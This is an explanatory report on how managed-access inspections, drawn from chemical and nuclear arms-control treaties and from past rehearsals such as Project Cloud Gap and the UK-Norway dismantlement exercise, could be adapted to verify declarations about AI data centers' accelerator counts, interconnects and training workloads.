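# Managed access procedures for mock inspections of AI data centers

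## What is a managed-access inspection, and why would an AI data center need one?

Managed access is a method of arms-control inspection for sites that hold secrets. The two sides negotiate limits on what the inspectors may see. If those limits prevent the inspectors from resolving a concern, the inspected side must resolve it some other way. Chemical and nuclear treaties contain such rules. No treaty extends them to AI data centers, the buildings where companies train and run AI models, though several researchers have proposed inspecting these sites.

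Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit the training of new AI models. One of them reports a site with 70,000 accelerators, the chips that do AI computation, and states that the site only runs existing models for users. The other state can see the building and its cooling plant in satellite pictures, but it cannot tell whether the building holds 70,000 accelerators or 90,000, or whether some of them are training a new model, so it asks to send inspectors. Even an honest owner has reason to hesitate, because the inspectors may report to a rival's intelligence service and the machines they want to see hold the owner's most valuable software.

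The *host* is the state together with the company that operates the site. The other state, or an international body, sends an *inspection team* to check the host's *declaration*, which is its formal statement of what the site contains and does. This is a much narrower task than finding out everything that goes on in the building. Under managed access the host may, for example, switch off a screen or keep the team out of a room. It breaks the rules if it does not then give the team another way to check the same thing, such as a measurement, a different record or a look at a similar room that the team picks.

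A *mock inspection* is a rehearsal at a real or realistic site, in which teams play the host and the inspectors under draft rules. It lets both sides find where the rules fail before they have to rely on them in a real dispute.

### Inside an AI data center

The most common accelerator is the data center GPU, a descendant of the graphics chip. A server is a metal case that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in tall cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in large rooms called data halls. With eight accelerators per server, the imaginary site would contain 8,750 servers. Some recent designs fit 72 accelerators in one rack, and a site using them would need just under a thousand racks.

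The building has two kinds of network. One uses very fast links to connect accelerators into clusters, which are groups that can work on one job over those links. The other connects the clusters to the outside world.

The rest of the plant supplies power and removes heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 accelerators in the class of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. By that ratio, the imaginary site draws about 70 megawatts. According to the same paper, satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. The rival state can therefore easily find this site, and its doubts are about what is inside.

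A cluster's workload is the computation it performs, and the two workloads that matter most here are training and inference. Training makes a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data, measuring the error in its outputs, slightly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, and repeating this for weeks or months. A large training run is spread over thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging results, so it needs fast links between them. Inference is running a trained model to answer users' requests, which leaves the weights unchanged. One request usually occupies a small group of accelerators, and the groups need to exchange little data with each other.

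The same accelerators can run both training and inference, so a host could honestly declare a site for inference and switch it to training a month later without moving any machines. Some training methods also resemble inference for much of the time, because the model generates large amounts of text and learns from it.

A rough calculation shows how much could hang on that. The size of a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), is

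accelerators × speed of each × share of that speed in real use × time.

If an imaginary site has 70,000 accelerators that each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 40 percent of that in practice, together they perform 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, puts the thresholds in existing national rules at around 10²⁶ FLOP. A run using all the accelerators would pass that figure in about 41 days. If the host diverted only 10,000 accelerators and left the rest to serve users, the run would take about nine and a half months. A yearly inspection that looked only at what was running that day could miss either run.

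### What the host has to protect

The host's first concern is protecting its model weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The host will also want to protect its code, which contains its methods for training models and running them cheaply. The same machines handle customer data, including users' questions and documents and the records of companies that rent capacity. The hardware may also be secret if a company designs its own accelerators or has found a better way to wire or cool them. Any visitor also learns something about site security, such as where the cameras are and what the routine is at the doors.

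These secrets can leak in different ways. A set of weights may contain a trillion numbers, far too many to memorize, so the main risk is that someone plugs a device into a port to copy them. But an experienced engineer could walk through a data hall and remember how the host arranged its network.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, defines confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, above all models, data and code, from unauthorized access. That definition leaves out some of what a host would worry about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Some hosts would therefore want to hide the number of accelerators that an inspection is meant to verify.

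Fears of this kind have obstructed agreements before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* cites both as warnings for AI. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026), a commentary from an Australian think tank, warns that an inspecting country with leading AI companies of its own could use a visit to spy on a rival's methods.

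### Three claims to check

A full declaration for the imaginary site would state how many accelerators it holds, how they are connected and what they are doing. Inspectors can check the first two by counting the accelerators and following the cables. It is harder to establish what the accelerators are doing, because a server that trained a model last week looks exactly like one that answered questions.

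Which claim matters most depends on the agreement. In its simplest form, a compute cap limits the computing capacity that a state or site may hold. To check compliance, inspectors multiply the number of accelerators of each type by that type's speed and compare the total with the limit. They do not need to know what the machines compute. The Lowy Institute describes a different cap, on the compute used to train new models. For this cap, the accelerator count gives only an upper bound, so inspectors must also distinguish training from other uses.

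A training threshold applies to single training runs above a certain size, which might need a license or a safety test. To check compliance, inspectors most need to know what type of work the site is doing. They also need to know how the accelerators are connected, because that determines how many can usefully join one run, and how many accelerators there are, so they can work out the largest run the site could have completed since their last visit.

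If a pause on large-scale training lets inference continue, verifying it depends heavily on the connections between chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for limits on the speed of these connections so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training. A stricter pause would require hosts to switch off their accelerators, and inspectors would need a reliable count of the accelerators and proof that they stayed off.

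These inspections cover only sites that the host has declared. Even a perfect inspection of the 70,000-accelerator site would reveal nothing about a second site that the host never mentioned. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located the facilities that house only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it could name the owners of 15.7 million. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

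### Who has proposed inspections

The early survey is by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They set out to detect two violations, unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, and they sort ten methods by the cooperation each one needs:

| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Little or no access to the suspected state | Remote sensing; whistleblowers; energy monitoring; customs data; financial intelligence |
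| The suspected state's permission | Inspections of data centers; of chip factories; of AI developers |
| Rules on how manufacturers build chips | Tracking of chip locations; automatic reports from chips |

At a data center, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, confirm that the site uses only approved chip models, add up its total computing power, look for signs of tampering, check the required security measures and read records of large training runs. Inspectors would also read activity logs from the chips themselves. These logs are especially important because, according to the survey, inspectors probably could not detect an unauthorized training run without some requirement for logging in the hardware. The survey also lists doctored logs and concealed hardware among the ways to cheat.

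Inspectors might come periodically, stay at the site continuously, or arrive at short notice to investigate a specific suspicion, which is known as a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues also describe managed access, without using the term, when they suggest that inspectors could have enough access to rule out an unauthorized training run but not enough to see exactly what tasks the machines perform. They do not explain how a host and an inspection team would agree on that level of access. They recommend exercises in which one side invents ways to hide a violation and the other looks for ways to catch it, which would be a mock inspection on paper.

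Later proposals mostly keep the inspectors and add equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, and cameras inside to watch for chips being removed or altered. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to interviews with staff. They call for pilot programs and adversarial tests because rivals could probably still get around the technical layers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on data center AI within a few years if they installed special-purpose hardware and built a data center that both sides had checked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes that a new international agency try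 out inspections at the largest clusters only, checking randomly chosen chips or racks. The draft treaty on superintelligence goes furthest and would place declared sites under continuous on-site verification.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections, so the idea is nearly standard among people who write about enforcing AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labor-intensive and does not provide continuous monitoring. The same review cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring against active deception. The framework's creators consider that level not yet feasible, and nobody has shown that inspectors would catch a host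 who had prepared for them.

The closest precedent is in US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, class on-site inspection of exported chips as an established method. In the procedure they recommend, the company provides an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks, and inspectors check a random sample on site. They suggest that the same methods could later serve international agreements. They also describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers. Verifying even the count, the simplest of the three claims, therefore requires more than looking at the racks.

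### No agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force lets one state inspect another's AI data centers. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On November 19, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump said afterward that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reports mentions inspections. The safety accord that Trump and the heads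 of AI companies signed in September includes independent audits, but it is voluntary and domestic (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Mock inspections can begin before there is a treaty. The Lowy Institute wants the Australian government to support voluntary pilots in which data center operators install verification instruments and let researchers in. A mock inspection could likewise start with one willing operator and a set of draft rules. Diplomats may need the extra time, since the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 but its members did not agree on a model text for nuclear inspections until the early 1970s.

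## What do the chemical and nuclear treaties let a host hide, and what must it show instead?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, already has detailed rules for managed access. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including places that state never declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry it out. The procedure is in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces under the title *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

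### The first 108 hours

The requesting state must name the host country, the point of entry where the inspectors will arrive, the type and size of the site, and the violation it suspects, and must give the information behind its suspicion. It may withhold the exact location at first, but the OPCW's Director-General must give it to the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. No citizen of the requesting state or the host may serve on the inspection team.

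The host cannot refuse a challenge inspection. Only the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one, and only if three quarters of its members find within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty (Bertha, 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Tucker (2002), in the expert workshop proceedings *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, puts the required majority at 31 of 41 members and considers such a vote extremely unlikely.

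Next, the two sides settle the perimeter of the area to be inspected. The requesting state draws a line at least 10 meters outside any building, without cutting through existing security fences. If the host objects, it may propose a different line that encloses the whole of the original one. The sides can negotiate for up to 24 hours at the point of entry. Even if they haven't agreed, the host must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival. They can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's line becomes final if they still disagree. The host must let inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival, which is the sum of the 36-hour and 72-hour limits. The text requires access "as soon as possible", but according to Tucker the US Department of Defense considers the full 108 hours an absolute right, though others dispute this.

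The host and then the inspectors monitor the exits while the talks go on. The host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter, and they may photograph, film and log the traffic from a band up to 50 meters wide outside it. They may also examine departing vehicles on a managed-access basis, but they may not search people or private cars. Tucker reports that the OPCW does not trust the host's own monitoring. He also describes a trial at a chemical plant in which dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums. The exemptions for people and private cars would matter more at a data center, because a car could carry several accelerators and a drive holding the records of a training run would fit in a pocket.

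Before the inspectors enter, the host briefs them on safety and logistics, gives them a scale map, and may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors then write a plan that names the areas they want to enter. The host may suggest changes at any stage. Wherever possible, the inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedures they find acceptable. Once they have access, they may stay for up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the host agrees to an extension.

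A host gets much less time if it has already declared the site. The declared boundary normally serves as the perimeter, so there is little to negotiate. At declared weapons stores, weapons plants and industrial plants, the briefing and the discussion of the plan can last at most three hours.

| Step | Undeclared site | Declared store or plant |
|---|---|---|
| Host learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The same |
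| Team reaches the perimeter | Within 36 hours of arrival | Within 24 hours of arrival |
| Inspectors get access | Within 108 hours of arrival | Within 3 hours of reaching the perimeter |
| Inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless extended | The same |

Inspectors could therefore be inside a declared plant 27 hours after landing, a quarter of the maximum time for an undeclared one. If the plant has a *facility agreement*, which sets the routes, instruments and limits for that site in advance, they may move freely within its terms. Most proposals for AI concern declared data centers, so the procedure for declared plants is the closer model.

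### What the host may cover

Paragraph 48 of Part X gives examples of how a host may protect information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put a cover, or *shroud*, over sensitive displays, stores and equipment;
- shroud computers and other electronic systems;
- log off computers and switch off devices that display data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
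- use *random selective access*, under which the inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings, or of the rooms and contents of a sensitive building;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The limit on sample analysis is the most precise of these protections. It restricts the analysis to what the inspectors came to find out, because a full analysis could reveal a company's product or process.

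Random selective access protects a host well but can miss a violation that takes up little space. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter any five. If the violation is in one building and they have no evidence of which one, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If it is spread over four buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to about 72 percent. Good intelligence improves these odds because the inspectors choose which buildings to enter.

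Covering a screen does limited harm to a chemical inspection, because the suspected weapon is a substance in a tank or drum and the computers are a secondary source of evidence. In a data center, the suspected violation takes place on the computers. A host that used every measure in paragraph 48 could cover the racks and log off the machines, leaving inspectors little to examine except the cooling plant. Under the CWC, a host may protect only what is "not related to chemical weapons", and an AI agreement would need an equivalent limit. That limit would be hard to write because model weights and training code are both direct evidence of training and among the host's most valuable secrets.

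### The duty to offer something else

In return, paragraph 41 obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. The host may take measures needed to protect national security, but it may not use any of these grounds to conceal a violation. The constitutional clause matters in the United States because, as Tucker notes, the government must obtain a criminal warrant if the owner of a private site refuses entry, and a separate warrant for each owner if there are several and all refuse. A data center could easily raise this problem, because one company may own the building, another the servers and a third the work running on them.

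Whenever the host gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means. Under paragraph 49, a host that has covered a machine or closed a room must make every reasonable effort to show that the machine or room has no part in the suspected violation. Paragraph 50 says it can do this by lifting part of the cover, letting inspectors look into the room from its entrance, or using another method. For example, a host that covers a reactor vessel because the vessel's design is a trade secret could let the team swab the outlet pipe and test the swab for listed chemicals only.

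This wording is softer than the usual summary of managed access, in which the host must resolve the concern. The CWC requires the host only to make every reasonable *effort* to do so, and Part X does not define what is reasonable. A host could offer three poor alternatives and argue that it had complied. However, the inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received and how far this allowed them to do their job. Other governments can then draw their own conclusions about an unhelpful host. The rule would be stronger in an AI agreement if the two sides listed acceptable alternatives in advance. A host that shrouded a rack would then know which measurement or record it had to provide.

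### Secrets after the inspectors leave

The CWC also has a Confidentiality Annex, which governs the handling of information that inspectors obtain. Paragraph 13 of this annex, in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, allows states to take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, provided they still demonstrate compliance.

The OPCW may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that is unrelated to compliance. The host can have information treated as confidential by designating it so. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one site can stay locked up there, which would suit a data center's network diagrams. Facility agreements must specify which areas inspectors may enter and how they may use records, samples, instruments and continuous monitoring equipment.

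OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after their service ends. If someone leaks information, the Director-General must investigate and impose discipline, and in serious cases may waive the person's immunity from prosecution. However, the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. A chemical company might accept that risk for a process recipe, but an AI company whose model weights leaked could lose its most valuable asset and have no claim against the OPCW. It therefore has good reason to insist that no inspection procedure could give inspectors access to the weights.

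The requesting state may also send an observer, who can make recommendations to the team and stay in contact with the embassy. Tucker points out that the observer, unlike the inspectors, has no duty to safeguard sensitive data. The host may refuse the observer, but the inspection report will record the refusal. For an AI company, the observer may be the most worrying visitor, since a rival government could choose an engineer who knows what to look for.

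### How the nuclear rules differ

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out two kinds of inspection that are easy to confuse. Routine safeguards inspections resemble an audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare them with what they can measure at agreed strategic points. The difference between the amount in the books and the amount physically present is called material unaccounted for:

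material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory.

A routine inspection thus tests whether declared material is where the state says it is, and is poorly suited to finding a laboratory the state did not declare. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), a standard text that states can add to their safeguards agreements. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. Under the protocol, a state's disclosures must range from uranium mines to nuclear waste and include research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

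The protocol calls its inspections complementary access, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints the rules. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice that states its reasons and planned activities. During certain visits to a nuclear site, including routine inspections, inspectors can ask to see any other place on the site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. If the agency has a question about a declaration, it must let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the access.

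Managed access is the subject of Article 7. A state can request it for any of three purposes:

- to prevent the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons;
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements;
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The state can announce in advance where it may want managed access. Whatever the two sides arrange, the agency must still be able to do enough to give "credible assurance" that the state is not hiding nuclear material or nuclear work at the location. This limit is firmer than the CWC's. It applies to the arrangement itself, so even a well-meant arrangement does not satisfy Article 7 if it leaves the inspectors unable to reach a conclusion. The article gives no test for credible assurance, so it is still a matter of judgment.

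The protocol also requires the state to offer alternatives to access, but this duty varies with the place. On a declared nuclear site, the state must give access to any location. At some other declared places, such as a research laboratory that handles no nuclear material, a state that is "unable" to give access must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency by other means.

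The AI equivalent of a routine inspection is checking that a site holds the 70,000 accelerators in its declaration. The equivalent of complementary access is the harder task of confirming that no undeclared training is happening there. An agreement would probably need both. Access at two hours' notice during an ordinary visit would be especially useful, because the host could not prepare every hall in that time.

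### Evidence that lingers

Both treaties rely on traces that are hard to remove. CWC inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil or wastewater around the perimeter as soon as they arrive there, days before they have a right to enter. Gate monitoring can include chemical detectors and sample analysis. The offer to test only for listed chemicals also makes sense only if traces remain.

Nuclear inspectors depend on residue even more in places that the state never declared. Under the Additional Protocol, they may go to such a location to collect environmental samples of air, water, vegetation, soil or surface smears. They may use radiation detectors or inspect the location visually only if the sample results don't settle the question. If the state cannot let them in, it must still make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means or at adjacent locations, such as a neighboring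 field, which may hold useful traces.

Lingering evidence also makes the CWC timetable tolerable. With the minimum notice, a host can have 120 hours between learning the location and admitting the inspectors. Tucker concedes that a violator may have time to remove incriminating evidence, but someone who has made nerve agent must also clean pipes, drains and soil well enough that laboratory tests find no trace.

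Training a model leaves no comparable residue. A host can stop a run with a command and switch the same accelerators to serving users well before the inspectors arrive. An accelerator's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the host can delete or rewrite ordinary logs. Five days would be more than enough time to remove most signs of even a very large run, which is why the hardware logs that Wasil and colleagues recommend are important.

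Hardware is harder to hide. If the site held 90,000 accelerators instead of the declared 70,000, the host would have to remove 2,500 eight-accelerator servers. With the minimum notice and the longest delay Part X allows, it would have 48 hours before the inspectors reached the perimeter, so it would need to move about 52 servers an hour. Some hosts could do that, but they would need trucks and many workers. The CWC timetable could therefore work tolerably well for checking a chip count but badly for checking a claim about workload. The exit monitoring rules also suit hardware better, since they cover vehicles of every kind but do not mention network cables, through which a data center's most important contents could leave.

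Inspectors can count items, apply seals, choose rooms at random and examine records in a data center much as they would elsewhere, because these methods don't depend on residue. Records need extra protection there because inspectors can't check them against chemical traces.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom jointly submitted a request for clarification in March 2026, and that Russia responded. Such a request is a milder step that leads to an exchange of letters but no visit by inspectors.

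By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States. Tucker gives three reasons why governments hold back from requesting inspections: political considerations, the need to protect the intelligence sources behind an accusation, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. John Bolton, then a senior US arms-control official, blamed the OPCW itself, calling it "a very troubled organization" in an interview quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*.

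Later explanations for the disuse of challenge inspections concern what states have done instead. The OPCW's Director-General wrote in 2025 that states had asked for ad hoc missions, in Syria and elsewhere, and that the treaty's drafters had designed challenge inspections for a different security environment. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why the United States and its allies launched missiles at Syria rather than use the procedure. Bertha adds that disuse leads to more disuse, because the longer states wait, the more attention the first inspection will attract and the more damage an inconclusive result would do.

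Some states have also weakened the obligation at home. The United States reserved the power to refuse an inspection that could threaten its security. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, judged that this directly contradicts the duty to accept challenge inspections. The Senate also barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The dispute behind such exceptions is old. Mathews, in *The First Review Conference of the CWC*, recalls that negotiators in 1992 disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be and how far states could protect unrelated secrets. The disagreement persisted after the treaty took effect, but it became less prominent because no inspection had made it urgent.

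The practical arrangements have gaps too. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for the inspectors. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the organization was also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026. These problems could slow an inspection, but they do not explain why no state has requested one in almost three decades.

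The political explanations are more persuasive, and they would apply equally to AI. A government that suspected a secret training run might have learned of it from a spy or a hacked network, and it would probably have its own data centers that it didn't want a rival to enter. Most of the AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared nevertheless rely on challenge inspections. Under the nuclear protocol, the IAEA decides where to go, so no government has to make a public accusation. A new AI agreement could copy that feature.

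The CWC's record doesn't show whether managed access works in a real dispute, because all practical experience with Part X comes from exercises. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred violations, or violators may have learned to ignore it. By 2002 at least eight countries, including Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, had held trial challenge inspections. Tucker cautions that these involved teams of roughly ten people and that a large military or industrial site could require far more.

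## What happened when managed access was rehearsed at weapons sites?

In 1967, thirty years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, US military officers spent four months inspecting American nuclear weapons while playing the role of foreign inspectors. The exercise, Field Test 34, was the culmination of Project Cloud Gap, which began in 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, the Defense Department and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran the project jointly to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible. The organizers hid fakes among the real weapons to measure how well the inspections worked, and they logged every secret the inspectors could have seen to measure how much the inspections revealed.

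### Field Test 34

The United States had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union moved 40,000. In 1965 it proposed that both countries obtain the material by destroying weapons in front of inspectors. US officials needed to know how much those inspectors would learn about weapon design, and whether they would believe what they saw. A test that took about 43 person-years of work examined these questions, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's declassified final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), gives the results.

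No single plant handled every stage of dismantling, so the test ran at four plants belonging to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then built US nuclear weapons. Inspectors first examined the weapons at Pantex in Texas. Staff took the weapons apart out of the inspectors' sight and sent the plutonium to Rocky Flats in Colorado, the uranium to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most of the casings and other parts to Paducah in Kentucky. The inspectors then went to those plants too. Plant staff kept the inspectors to set routes and hid unrelated work behind partitions, curtains or plastic sheeting.

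The 72 objects came in four identical batches, each with ten real weapons and eight fakes. The four types of fake ranged from a practice bomb with a ball of plutonium inside, the easiest to spot, to a training warhead from a Hawk missile, which the planners expected to fool everyone. The inspectors worked in teams of two or four and had to call an object real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. They had four levels of access, each including everything allowed at the level below.

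| Level | What inspectors could do with a weapon | Correct calls | Fakes caught | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Measure the outside and record the weight; tape covered markings and access doors | 48% | 3% | 34 |
| A2 | Look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 40% | 41 |
| A3 | Take photographs and use neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 75% | 53% | 60 |
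| A4 | Study X-ray plates | 80% | 62% | 112 |

The last column covers the whole exercise, including plant tours and laboratory work. It counts some items more than once, because inspectors could learn the same thing in different places. When each item is counted once, the lowest level exposed 33 items and the highest exposed 60.

At the lowest level, the teams were right only 48 percent of the time, whereas calling every object real would have been right 56 percent of the time. They missed nearly all the fakes, as the planners had expected, and also rejected 15 percent of the real weapons. The agency concluded that many of their calls were mostly guesses.

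X-rays were the worst trade-off for the host because they exposed 52 more classified items, counting repeats, but raised the share of correct judgments by only five percentage points. The agency also asked anonymous experts to score how valuable each level would be to a foreign government. Their average score was 27 for the third level and 97 for the fourth. Even with X-rays, no team identified every object in a batch.

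The AEC sent classification specialists to every inspection to log the secrets exposed, whether or not the inspectors noticed them. Analysts then searched the inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs and found, on average, 56 percent of the exposed items. The agency attributed the missing items to the inspectors' limited skill. The inspectors were officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, and a rival's weapon designers would presumably have collected more.

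Some leaks were hard to foresee. Nobody had taped over an antenna on the outside of one weapon, and the antenna's length revealed the frequency of the weapon's radar. One team picked up a tiny sample of radioactive material in a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analyzing it revealed classified information.

Inspectors did far worse when they depended on the host's instruments. They used the plants' laboratories to check the purity and composition of the recovered uranium and plutonium, but plant staff had rigged some of the equipment. At Oak Ridge, for example, staff could change a mass spectrometer's reading by remote control. Across the whole test, staff falsified 187 sample operations and the inspectors caught seven. Most of those detections followed an equipment failure or a slip by laboratory staff. In one case, a technician mentioned in front of the inspectors that someone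 had changed a part the night before. Three professional scientists from the company that ran Oak Ridge then faced 12 falsified operations and caught none. The agency recommended that inspectors have complete control over any laboratory they use. Inspectors at an AI data center would be in a similar position if they relied on the host's software to report on its machines.

The inspectors also could not reconcile the weight of the weapons that arrived with the weight of the material that came out. For one batch, the totals differed by 800 pounds, which was about 3 percent of the weight of a batch but equal to about 93 percent of the fissile material recovered from one. The totals could therefore have agreed to within a few percent while most of the fissile material was missing. The agency blamed poor scales, different record systems and careless arithmetic, and advised weighing fissile material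 separately. An inspector who tried to infer a chip count from a site's total power use would face the same difficulty, since a 3 percent error at a site with 70,000 accelerators would amount to 2,100 of them.

### Tools and empty boxes

A month after the test, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's staff sent the commissioners their own assessment, *Project Cloud Gap* (1967). The staff were as worried about the plants as about the weapons. Even fairly modest access, especially at Pantex and Oak Ridge, had revealed sensitive designs through jigs, fixtures and other tools, as well as handling equipment and shipping containers.

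A fixture has to match the part it holds, so measuring the empty fixture reveals something about the part. During the test, inspectors worked out the dimensions of nuclear cores from the empty containers used to carry them. The containers were not classified when considered apart from weapons. Covering the weapon itself would not have prevented inspectors from learning the dimensions this way.

The AEC's staff therefore wanted a single facility, completely separate from production and routine retirement work, with no equipment that revealed weapon designs. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency agreed and proposed using tools not specific to any one weapon. It estimated that the lowest level of access would then expose one classified item instead of 34, provided staff also masked the weapons' surfaces, crushed or smelted the ordinary parts and blended the uranium. But inspectors would have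 very little confidence that they were seeing real weapons. With X-rays, even the special facility would expose 59 items, because nearly all of them came from the weapons themselves.

An ordinary AI data center is more like the plants of 1967, since its builders did not design the layout of racks, cables and cooling for foreign inspectors. The closest equivalent to the dedicated facility is the data center that Harack and colleagues propose, which both sides would check.

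The AEC's staff had doubted beforehand that the test was worth holding, and the results did not change their minds. They had expected few surprises, though this objection is less convincing given the antenna and the empty containers. They also pointed out that, for the purposes of the US proposal, officials had decided it did not matter whether either country destroyed real weapons, as long as each handed over the agreed amount of fissile material. This second objection is a good one. Inspectors should not have to establish facts the agreement does not depend on, because each extra fact puts more of the host's secrets at risk. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, by contrast, recommended another full rehearsal, using the actual buildings and weapon types, before any foreign inspectors came.

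### Torland and Luvania

The planners of the 1967 test did not try to hide the weapons' secrets, because they wanted to see what would leak. Four decades later, Britain and Norway rehearsed ways to protect such secrets, with a non-governmental organization, VERTIC, observing. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) describes the result.

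The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Britain from helping other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, so the two governments swapped roles and used no weapon material. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and had invited Luvania to follow one through the process. A source of radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the bomb's core. Luvania's inspectors toured the mock weapons laboratory in Norway in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 for the dismantling.

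Torland used a fuller version of the measures that the chemical treaty permits. Its staff checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. The inspectors then simulated changing into clothes that Torland supplied. Escorts accompanied them in the secure area, where Torland had shrouded sensitive objects and marked zones the inspectors could not enter. Torland provided all the instruments, and its own staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched. It issued numbered notepads at the entrance and collected them at the exit to review the notes. Outside the secure area, the inspectors had an office where they could use their own computers.

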